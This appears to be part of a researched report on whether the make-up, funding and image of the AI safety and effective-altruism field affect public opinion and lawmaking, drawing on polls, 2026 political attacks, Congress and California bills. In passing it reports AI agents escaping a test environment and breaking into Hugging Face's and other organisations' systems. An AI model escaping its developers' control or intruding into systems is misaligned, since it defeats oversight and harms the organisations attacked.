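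There is strong evidence that demographic make-up affects trust in elected bodies, but only weak evidence that it affects belief in what experts say. Women are more worried about AI than men, according to Trippenbach and colleagues, although men have delivered most of the warnings. If people mainly believed speakers of their own sex, men would more likely be the more worried group. A smaller effect is still possible, since women might be even more worried if they had heard the warnings from other women. But on this evidence, an organisation that could change only one thing about its witnesses would do better to make them independent of a single donor than to match them to the audience's age, race or sex.

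## Has the public noticed who is behind AI safety, and does it mind?

In early 2025 hardly any Americans knew what effective altruism was, and most of those who did liked it. Many more may have heard of it since September 2026, when the Trump administration stepped up its attacks on the movement. Pollsters found widespread worry about AI that month, but they asked about AI and the companies that build it, not about effective altruists.

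### Who had heard of effective altruism?

In experiments on messengers, researchers tell participants who is speaking, but outside the laboratory most people don't know who works on AI safety. Between February and April 2025, the think tank Rethink Priorities gave about 5,600 American adults a list of terms and asked which they had heard of. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 12 per cent would claim to have heard of effective altruism. It published the results on the EA Forum.

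However, 8 per cent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term Rethink Priorities had made up. So people who picked effective altruism also had to say whether they had a basic understanding of it and, if so, explain it briefly. To pass the stricter of two tests, an explanation had to clearly mention a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or a person or scandal linked to the movement. Definitions copied from the internet didn't count. Between 1 and 2 per cent of adults passed the looser test, which allowed vaguer answers, and less than 1 per cent passed the stricter one. The true share may be somewhat higher, because anyone who knew the term but didn't bother to explain it would have failed.

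Few people knew the name of effective altruism (EA), even after the FTX scandal. Sixteen per cent said they had heard of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, and 20 per cent said they had heard of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had publicly promoted EA before his conviction for fraud. Only 4 per cent said they had heard of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety. Respondents said they had heard of Nick Bostrom and William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, about as often as they said they had heard of a fake item on the list.

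Men were two to three times as likely as women to know what effective altruism was. Awareness was also higher among people aged 25 to 45, people with higher incomes and more education, and graduates of elite universities. Journalists and political staff often fit that description, so they may know the movement much better than the average adult.

Among people who passed either test, 65 to 70 per cent felt positive about effective altruism and 20 to 28 per cent felt negative. These percentages are imprecise because only 1 to 2 per cent of the 5,600 respondents passed, or about 55 to 110 people. Rethink Priorities found no reliable change from the previous year, although *Pulse 2024* reported that 51 per cent of those who passed the stricter test were positive and 38 per cent negative. People who knew about FTX rated the movement lower than those who didn't, so the scandal may have hurt its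 image with the few who had heard of both.

Rethink Priorities then described effective altruism in a few sentences to people who hadn't heard of it. Fifty-seven per cent responded positively, 36 per cent were neutral and 7 per cent responded negatively. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to respond positively (67 against 50 per cent). Women, Black adults and Hispanic adults also liked the idea more than average, although fewer of them had heard of it. The description mentioned AI as one of several causes but didn't describe the movement's members, so the survey doesn't show whether people would mind that most members are white men.

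Awareness of effective altruism (EA) is also an imperfect measure of awareness of AI safety. A voter might know several AI safety researchers from television without having heard of EA, or be able to define EA without knowing that its members are mostly young and male.

### What could a bad image cost?

If a share *p* of the public knows about a group, and knowing lowers a person's trust by *d* points, average trust falls by *p* × *d*. If those who know lose 10 points of trust, the average falls by 0.2 points when 2 per cent of the public knows and by 5 points when 50 per cent does.

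Even if everyone in the 2 per cent who knew what effective altruism was went from complete trust to none, the average on a 100-point scale would fall by only 2 points. Most of them liked the movement. Taking the highest figures from the 2025 survey, 28 per cent of them, or about one adult in 180, disliked it. Dislike of effective altruism can't have had much direct effect on American public opinion at that time.

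It could have had an indirect effect. An editor who dislikes effective altruists might not publish their warnings, or might publish them under a sceptical headline that would make readers trust them less, even if those readers learned nothing about the movement. The formula leaves this out. It also treats awareness as fixed, though in 2026 more people with very large audiences began talking about effective altruism.

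### July to November 2026

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's experimental agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, says there were more than 1,200 agents. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading American AI companies signed an open letter, Pacing the Frontier, asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the incident.

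Around 9 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon said people there believed AI could kill everyone before the end of the decade, according to *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer's defence of effective altruism, a movement his work helped to inspire. The Stanford Review reports that Coxon's thread on X drew 175 million views. Three days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within hours.

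The administration stepped up its attacks on effective altruism in the middle of that month. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Forlini also quotes the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, on the movement's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, who called its ideology "dangerous". President Trump dismissed the risk from AI as a hoax. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that a memo attacking the movement as alarmist, globalist and sectarian circulated in the White House in the last full week of September. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism.

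In the press, the New York Post called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (November 2026). The White House memo also accused the movement of putting "shrimp over families", apparently a reference to its work on animal welfare. The administration was already hostile eight months before the Hugging Face incident. Roytburg reported in November 2025 that David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, had accused the movement of being a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

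### What did the attackers object to?

The officials objected to the movement's ideas and its influence on AI policy, and none of their reported remarks concerned its members' race or sex. Forlini does connect the hostility to demographics, suggesting that a group of mostly white, male, young and highly educated people is easy to caricature as elitist and out of touch. But she calls EA a textbook target for Trump mainly because most of its members lean left and some have argued for open borders. If she is right, the field's lack of political diversity made it more vulnerable to the administration's attacks than its lack of women did.

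The field's close social ties also made it an easier target. The Stanford Review accuses effective altruists of planning the whole sequence of events to win support for a slowdown. Much of its evidence consists of relationships. It points out that METR's founder started an EA society at Exeter, that one of the investigators is married to Paul Christiano, and that the nonprofits that helped with the open letter had EA donors or former EA staff. It adds that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before Coxon's thread appeared.

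This is weak evidence for the accusation. The interview shows that Coxon arranged publicity in advance, as people who resign in protest often do. OpenAI itself disclosed the escape, and nothing in the article suggests that anyone staged it. Still, the newspaper could fill many paragraphs with shared donors, old employers and romantic partners because the field has so many of them. A reader who first learns about AI safety from an article like this hears about the field's warnings and its private connections at the same time.

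### Did the attacks fail?

Forlini thinks anti-AI feeling has grown since the administration's social media campaign began, and cites a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans said AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. One figure can't show growth. Other pollsters also found a great deal of concern in September, though:

- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.
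- In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 55 per cent said slowing down would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.
- In an AP-NORC poll of 24 to 28 September, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent too slowly, according to Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

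Comparisons between these results and older ones from different pollsters don't mean much, because the pollsters used different wording and answer options. In April, 44 per cent said AI was developing too quickly, in a Politico survey that Viral Trends Report's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) reposted. Compared with that, AP-NORC's 64 per cent would suggest a rise of 20 points. But in December 2025, YouGov found that 77 per cent were concerned that AI could threaten humanity, and Politico's 63 per cent would suggest a fall of 14 points.

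Repeated questions are a better guide. The table below shows five, drawn from the Reuters/Ipsos poll, Euronews (2026, on Pew's surveys), Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*, Gallup (2026) and Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026).

| Source | Americans who | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euronews, on Pew | are more concerned than excited about AI | 37% (2021) | 52% (2026) |
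| Fox News | are extremely or very worried (voters only) | 56% (2023) | 63% (December 2025) |
| Gallup | think AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Rutgers University | are angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |
| The Straits Times, on Reuters/Ipsos | think AI is bad for society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |

The increases that Pew, Fox News and Rutgers found all came before the Department of War posted its slogan. Gallup's figure had been 40 per cent in 2023, so the latest rise only returned it to that level. Only the Reuters/Ipsos question was asked in the weeks just before and just after the attacks intensified, and a change of three points between two samples of about 1,300 people could easily be chance. Concern clearly didn't collapse in September, but it is much harder to say whether it grew because of the attacks or in spite of them.

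For one thing, a lot else was happening. Coxon had just resigned, the heads of the largest AI companies had asked for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed news of the request. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model over safety concerns in the same month, and that AI agents had broken into the websites of companies and government agencies. Without the attacks, these events might have made people even more worried.

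People's views of Trump may also affect how they respond to his attacks on effective altruism. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 per cent disapproved of how he was handling AI. People who dislike him may ignore the attacks or even think better of the movement because of them, while his supporters may do the opposite. If the attacks made Democrats more worried and Republicans less, the national average might hardly move. Pointer reports that 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. But in December 2025 Fox News had already found Democrats keener than Republicans on a slower pace, so the difference between the parties began before the September attacks.

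Much of the public's concern about AI may not come from AI safety groups. According to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, 72 per cent of voters already wanted to slow AI down in 2023. A truck driver in Minnesota told the Associated Press that his biggest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, and he mentioned *Terminator* when he talked about machines killing people. If he is typical, discrediting effective altruism would do little to reassure the public.

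The September polls also came too early to measure the full campaign. Reuters/Ipsos finished interviewing before reports of the White House memo appeared, and AP-NORC finished within about two weeks of the Department of War's post. The newspapers' attacks continued into the autumn.

People can distrust effective altruism and still worry about AI. The administration may have persuaded many people that effective altruists are a cult without persuading them that AI is safe. No pollster appears to have published a 2026 survey that asked Americans about effective altruism itself. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that people were now curious about the movement, and pointed to attendance at an effective altruism conference in New York in October. But its attendees aren't representative of the public.

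Rethink Priorities could settle part of this by repeating its 2025 questions, including the request for an explanation. A new poll without that request would overstate awareness, perhaps badly, because people who had seen the slogan might recognise only the words. If real awareness had risen to 20 per cent, and knowing about the movement now lowered trust by 10 points, average trust would have fallen by 2 points. That is ten times the loss at 2 per cent awareness, but still small compared with the majorities who want AI slowed down.

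### The messengers people recognise

Most Americans know AI companies and their bosses far better than any AI safety organisation. In the 2025 survey, 62 per cent had heard of OpenAI and 18 per cent of Sam Altman. So when voters heard a call for a slowdown in September 2026, they probably connected it with the companies.

The public doesn't trust AI companies much. TechSpot reports that a CNBC poll asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and at least 65 per cent distrusted each one. More than two-thirds distrusted Amodei and Altman, among others (Common Dreams, 2026). TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reports that 59 per cent of Britons had an unfavourable view of AI companies, with little difference between men and women or between supporters of different parties.

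Despite this distrust, far more Americans favoured a slowdown than opposed one. They may have already wanted one and paid little attention to who else was asking for it. Or they may have wanted AI companies regulated because they distrusted them. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. A voter who thinks Altman can't be trusted has good reason to support rules for his company, even when he is asking for them, so distrust of the people proposing such rules doesn't have to reduce support for them.

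An AI safety nonprofit can't count on the same reaction, because its proposals mostly restrain other people. If voters see it as an ally of the companies, the companies' bad reputation could hurt it. The Standard's *Effective Altruism* (2026) describes the close overlap between Amodei's circle and the movement. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the EA charity evaluator GiveWell, once shared a home with Amodei and is married to his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. A voter who learned this might suspect that the nonprofits want rules that suit Anthropic, though nobody has measured how many voters know it.

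### What do people worry about?

In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that women and people on lower incomes were considerably more concerned about AI than average. The field that works on AI's risks, by contrast, is mostly male and highly educated. Only 31 per cent of respondents were confident that AI would benefit humanity, and 42 per cent thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33 per cent thought they did.

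About 60 per cent of people in Seismic's survey and other polls said they worried about losing control of AI, even though existential risk came last of six themes in the message test that Trippenbach and colleagues ran in October 2025. The youngest adults ranked it fourth.

Trippenbach and colleagues attributed the low ranking partly to an AI takeover being unlike anything people had experienced, whereas everyone could imagine losing a job. The Hugging Face incident changed that to some extent, because people could now read about real AI agents that had escaped from their developers. In the AP-NORC poll two months later, about eight in ten Americans said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as said so about protecting workers. But AP-NORC asked people to rate each priority separately, so they might still put jobs first if they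 had to choose. Repeating the October 2025 test would show whether they do.

Voters also gave AI little weight compared with other issues. In Seismic's survey, people ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported on a poll of 3,008 registered American voters. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. One voter in four thought extinction was likely but didn't put AI in their top two, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both.

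That poll ended on 3 June 2026, seven weeks before the Hugging Face disclosure, and AI may well have become a higher priority for voters since then. If it hasn't, public concern may have limited influence on the law. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that elites and institutions largely decide policy on issues that voters consider low priorities. Legislators' and officials' opinions of the AI safety field would then matter more than the public's.

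## Does the field's image change what policymakers do?

Few American voters in 2025 could have said who works on AI safety, but many legislators and their aides deal with the field directly, so their opinion of it could matter even if the public has none. Between 2023 and 2026, AI safety groups gained substantial access to governments but won few binding laws. The politicians who turned them down usually cited innovation, competition with China or flaws in a particular bill, rather than anything to do with the advocates' image.

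### How advice becomes law

An advocate first needs a meeting or an invitation to testify. Someone in the legislator's office then has to understand the proposal and turn it into a bill, and few offices have anyone who knows much about AI. Committee chairs and party leaders decide whether the bill gets a vote. In the United States, most bills need the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and overriding a president's veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Throughout this process, legislators consider their constituents, their party and the donors who might fund them or their opponents in the next election.

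A bad image could hurt the field early on, when an aide decides which emails to answer and whose advice to trust. It could also help opponents later by giving wavering legislators an excuse to vote no. It probably matters least once a party's leaders have taken a position.

Politicians do not always give their real reasons. A senator who discounts a witness for being young, white and male is unlikely to admit it, so silence about witnesses' demographics proves very little. Silence about the field's donors is more informative, because attacks on billionaires are often popular and a politician who distrusted those donors would have good reason to say so.

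### Paid fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* revealed that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had effectively created in 2022. Horizon fellows worked for Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with Majority Leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Another fellow, who had come to Congress straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI companies.

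Critics objected to the money, the secrecy and the fellows' likely priorities. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the arrangement a conflict of interest because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of who was backing the fellows. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that they would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation and other present harms. Horizon replied that it didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or choose which offices they joined. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks and would also value ideological diversity.

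The article seems to have done the fellows little harm. Heinrich's office and the House Science Committee defended the arrangement, and the Senate Commerce Committee had already hired its fellow full-time. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge recommends donations to Horizon, so it has a reason to stress good news, but fellows clearly weren't forced out in large numbers.

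The field's message was also reaching policymakers. Jeff Alstott of the think tank RAND testified to a Senate panel about existential risk. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity. The Republican senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", Politico reported.

Reliance on one donor therefore brought the field influence as well as bad publicity. Supporters and critics agreed that the network had grown because Washington had so few staff with technical expertise. A single rich funder could fill that gap quickly. Many small donors might have aroused less suspicion but placed fewer people.

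Two months later, in December 2023, the field's insularity did draw an official rebuke. Leaders of the House Science Committee from both parties wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which was setting up an American AI Safety Institute and planned to fund outside research. They complained about a lack of open competition for the money and said that findings in AI safety research were often "self-referential" and hadn't benefited from criticism by outside experts. This is probably the clearest case of legislators citing a form of homogeneity as a reason for caution, though they meant a closed intellectual circle, not a shortage of women or people of colour. The institute went ahead despite their letter.

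### The British summit and the American executive order

By the autumn of 2023, researchers with ties to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on regulating advanced AI, according to Politico. In November the government held a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also founded an AI Safety Institute to test such models.

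Before the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, more than 100 organisations, including trade unions, publicly complained to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the event shut out the people and workers whom AI would affect most. Despite this complaint about homogeneity, the summit still focused on the most advanced models. The field didn't get binding rules, but Sunak's stated reason was that governments should not rush to regulate a technology they didn't yet understand.

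Days before the summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training plans and share the results of safety tests. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that month that RAND's work had informed "a key executive action", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Leaders have reason to exaggerate their influence to their own staff. Biden also had other prompts, including a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI, which his deputy chief of staff said had added to the president's worries.

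The field had some of its greatest successes just as journalists were exposing who funded it. The publicity didn't prevent those successes, though it may have come too late to affect decisions that officials had nearly made.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal it for hindering innovation and imposing "Radical Leftwing ideas". That phrase may have referred to the order's sections on discrimination and workers' rights rather than safety tests. Trump also revoked dozens of Biden's other orders and memoranda that day, on subjects unrelated to AI.

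The AI safety field was about as male, white and tightly connected in January 2025 as in October 2023, so its make-up alone can't explain why federal policy reversed, but the change of president can. The field's reputation had worsened somewhat in between because a jury had convicted Sam Bankman-Fried of fraud. However, the new president was cancelling his predecessor's orders wholesale and hardly needed that as a reason.

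### California's SB 1047

California came closer than Congress to making the field's proposals binding. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to hire outside auditors, keep the ability to shut such a model down, and assess whether it could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. One of the bill's sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy.

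Opponents attacked the bill over its sponsors' connections. They pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a company that might profit from demand for safety testing, and Hendrycks gave up his stake. Both houses of the legislature still passed the bill by wide margins in August 2024, so the attacks did not put off most legislators.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, so it might miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also thought it should consider whether people would use a model in high-risk settings. He did not criticize the bill's sponsors, and he agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

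Newsom had other reasons to hesitate. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and he began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it. One of them, Zoe Lofgren, argued that it focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected harms AI was already causing. She would presumably have objected to those priorities no matter who had proposed the bill.

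Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, a milder bill that Wiener had also written. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Two of SB 1047's three sponsors backed it, which suggests that Newsom had objected to the first bill's contents rather than its backers. But in the meantime he had commissioned a report on AI policy from experts he chose, among them Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised SB 1047. He might have done this because he doubted the first bill's backers, so their credibility could have played a part in the veto, though he never said so.

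### A campaigner's record of 140 briefings

The most detailed account of how legislators react in person comes from Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes introductory briefings that García Martínez gave between September 2024 and February 2026 for ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants a ban on superintelligence. Parliamentarians attended 126 of the briefings, and only staff attended the other 14. About 42 per cent of the sample were members of the House of Commons, 35 per cent sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

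ControlAI asked parliamentarians to support a statement that called for binding regulation and mentioned the risk of extinction. The first staff and MPs who saw it predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but more than 100 parliamentarians had signed by February 2026. The first ten were the hardest to win. After 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and each new signature took less work.

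A legislator's party made less difference to these meetings than García Martínez had expected. It mattered more whether the legislator had studied computer science, had worked on other problems that need coordination, such as environmental ones, or had a child in the technology industry. The obstacles she describes are mostly lack of time, unfamiliarity with AI and uncertainty about what one legislator could do, and they don't include who funds or staffs the AI safety field.

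This evidence is useful but probably understates any problem with the field's image. Legislators who distrusted AI safety groups could decline the meeting, and those who came were generally too polite to criticise their visitors. García Martínez is also a woman with training in economics and international affairs, so her record can't show how the same people would have received a young male programmer from Berkeley.

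She opened with a list of Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company executives who had warned of extinction, because she felt she lacked the authority to make the case alone. Some legislators suspected that the executives were exaggerating AI's power in order to attract investors. In response, she pointed to scientists and employees who had given up jobs or money to speak out.

ControlAI has also helped less diverse groups of speakers get a hearing. Andrea Miotti, who runs it, says its work led to hearings on superintelligence in the Canadian Parliament. The seven witnesses he names, from ControlAI, MIRI and other parts of the field, are all men. Their lack of diversity didn't keep them from being invited, though committees often hear witnesses and then ignore their advice.

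### Congress before and after the incidents

Nate Soares, who runs MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, has given Congress much the same warning both when lawmakers were receptive and when they weren't. He told Intelligencer that he used to fight for their attention. After the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, a meeting he had arranged with one representative drew about six, who asked how much time was left and what they should do, according to the newsletter thezvi.

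The news had changed in the meantime, but Soares and MIRI had not become any more representative of the country. His experience is good evidence that events can give someone access to policymakers that he had struggled to get before. But it doesn't show that the messenger is irrelevant, because someone else might have gained access sooner or drawn a larger crowd.

All five witnesses at a later Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI were men. Three came from the field's best-known organisations: METR, Apollo Research and the AI Futures Project. An observer quoted by thezvi thought most of the senators asked good questions, understood terms such as "misalignment", and wanted new laws and tougher liability for AI companies. The observer admired the witnesses and may have overlooked doubts about them. Still, there is no sign in this account that the senators reacted as the public did in the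 experiments on legislatures described earlier, where people trusted all-male panels less.

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, became convinced of the danger of AI after reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book, thezvi reports. That would be surprising if billionaire funding made the left unwilling to listen to AI safety arguments. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders went on to propose a ban on superintelligence.

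In public, however, Casar relied on other authorities. In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), he cited a poll in which about 70 per cent of Americans supported an immediate ban, and called the matter a national security issue. At a conference covered in MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he pointed to warnings signed by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. He may have thought that colleagues would find voters and chief executives more persuasive than two writers from Berkeley. The field can influence a legislator this way without having much credibility with the legislator's colleagues.

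Soares also helped develop a bill on AI threats with Rep. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, according to Sherman's office. But Sherman had been worried about superintelligent machines since at least 2007, so Soares was advising someone who already agreed with him.

The most direct testimony about lost credibility comes from a senior House Democrat quoted anonymously in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). The lawmaker thought Coxon was wrong and said that people who arrive with "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker was objecting to the predictions, not to the kind of person making them. The lawmaker also supported a special committee on AI, partly because it would spare the office's staff from having to learn about the subject.

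Other lawmakers criticized the people raising the alarm but supported action. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that donate to liberal causes. The same week, he called the situation "scary stuff" and said he hoped for progress on a bipartisan bill against catastrophic risks, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal story published by Hindustan Times. If Cruz meant both things, his suspicion of the nonprofits didn't stop him from supporting regulation, though it may have affected how strict a law he would accept.

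WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and an opinion piece in Fortune (2026) describe several bills that would do some of what the field wants.

| Bill | Main sponsors | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (Republican), Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers submit their most advanced models for testing before deployment | Introduced in the Senate, autumn 2025 |
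| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte (Republican), Trahan (Democrat) | Require audits, and let the government suspend development that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (Democrat), Moran (Republican) | Make developers keep the ability to shut down advanced systems | Introduced in the House, July 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) | Pause advanced development until a new department sets rules, and ban superintelligence | Introduced in both chambers, September 2026, and sent to committees |

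None of the bills had become law by 4 December 2026, and lawmakers still disagreed about the core of a final bill and about whether a federal law should override state rules, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January.

### The White House and China

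The Trump administration has been the field's most powerful opponent, and in September 2026 its officials attacked effective altruism by name. Their response to a similar request from people with a different image can help show whether the movement's image caused their opposition.

In the same month, Amodei, Elon Musk and other AI executives called for a slowdown. Amodei is close to effective altruists, but Musk had spent heavily to elect Trump. Trump dismissed the executives too. According to WLRN, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Later that month he told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He would probably have rejected a slowdown even if nobody had heard of effective altruism.

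The administration had resisted regulation long before that month. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, records a January hearing at which the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, defended Trump's order against state AI laws. He argued that a patchwork of state rules would favour the largest technology companies, because they could best afford to comply.

Rivalry with China was the other main reason for inaction. The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Some advocates also use the idea of a race when they try to answer this argument. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, told a House committee that there are two races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and one by humanity against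 its own creation (Beall, 2025). Casar compares the competition to a race whose winner falls off a cliff. A legislator who believes only in the race with China will oppose a slowdown regardless of who proposes it.

Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of a rapid approach to superintelligence, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The field still failed to persuade the administration to change its policy, and a lack of attention can't fully explain why.

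It may since have lost access there. In September, Trump signed a largely voluntary accord on AI safety with the heads of six technology companies, AP reports. Johnson likewise wanted any regulation to be a partnership with the industry, and said Congress was less qualified to write the rules than the people at the frontier of AI (Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike*). Safety nonprofits might have had more influence if officials hadn't regarded them as political enemies. But governments usually negotiate with the companies they want to restrain, because only those companies can carry out the agreement.

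Congress remained much more open. The same week Trump called the danger a hoax, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on existential risk, held a conference in Washington. The scheduled speakers included Sanders, Blumenthal, two House Democrats and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, according to Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026).

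### Money

AI companies can afford far more contact with legislators than AI safety groups can. Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to figures that García Martínez cites. In one round of visits to the Capitol in June 2026, Altman saw or planned to see the leaders of both parties in the House, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Sanders. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* adds that members of both parties were wary of working with the industry. Polls show that most young Americans distrust Altman too. He got the meetings because his company matters, so people who are powerful enough can get access despite a bad image. AI safety nonprofits have much less power to rely on.

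The industry also threatened to spend against its critics. García Martínez describes plans to unseat politicians who obstructed AI development by putting up to $200 million into two super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same strategy.

The election results show little about whether the spending worked. Hindustan Times reports that industry groups spent tens of millions of dollars, generally chose one-sided races and sometimes cancelled each other out. Anthropic, for instance, had given $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. A committee that backs likely winners will have an impressive record even if it never changes a result. The money may matter more as a threat, which election results would not show. A legislator who sees a colleague attacked can avoid the same treatment by keeping quiet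 about AI.

### The midterms and the news

Democrats won control of both chambers in November 2026. 80,000 Hours says they will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 Senate seats. It guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the backlash against Republicans, so voters were mostly reacting to other issues.

The change of party control in the House could affect AI policy more than any improvement in the field's image. In September, House Republican leaders scheduled a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but gave no sign of planning broader AI regulation, Solender reports. The House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, promised to make AI a priority. If the House passes a safety bill in 2027, the obvious explanation will be that new leaders choose which bills get a vote.

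Legislators most often cite incidents as their reason for acting. Ten House members, three of them Republicans, wrote to congressional leaders in September asking for urgent legislation and called the attack on Hugging Face a turning point. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. 80,000 Hours thinks the attack and Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress. The organisation has roots in effective altruism, so it might have been tempted to credit the movement's years of advocacy instead.

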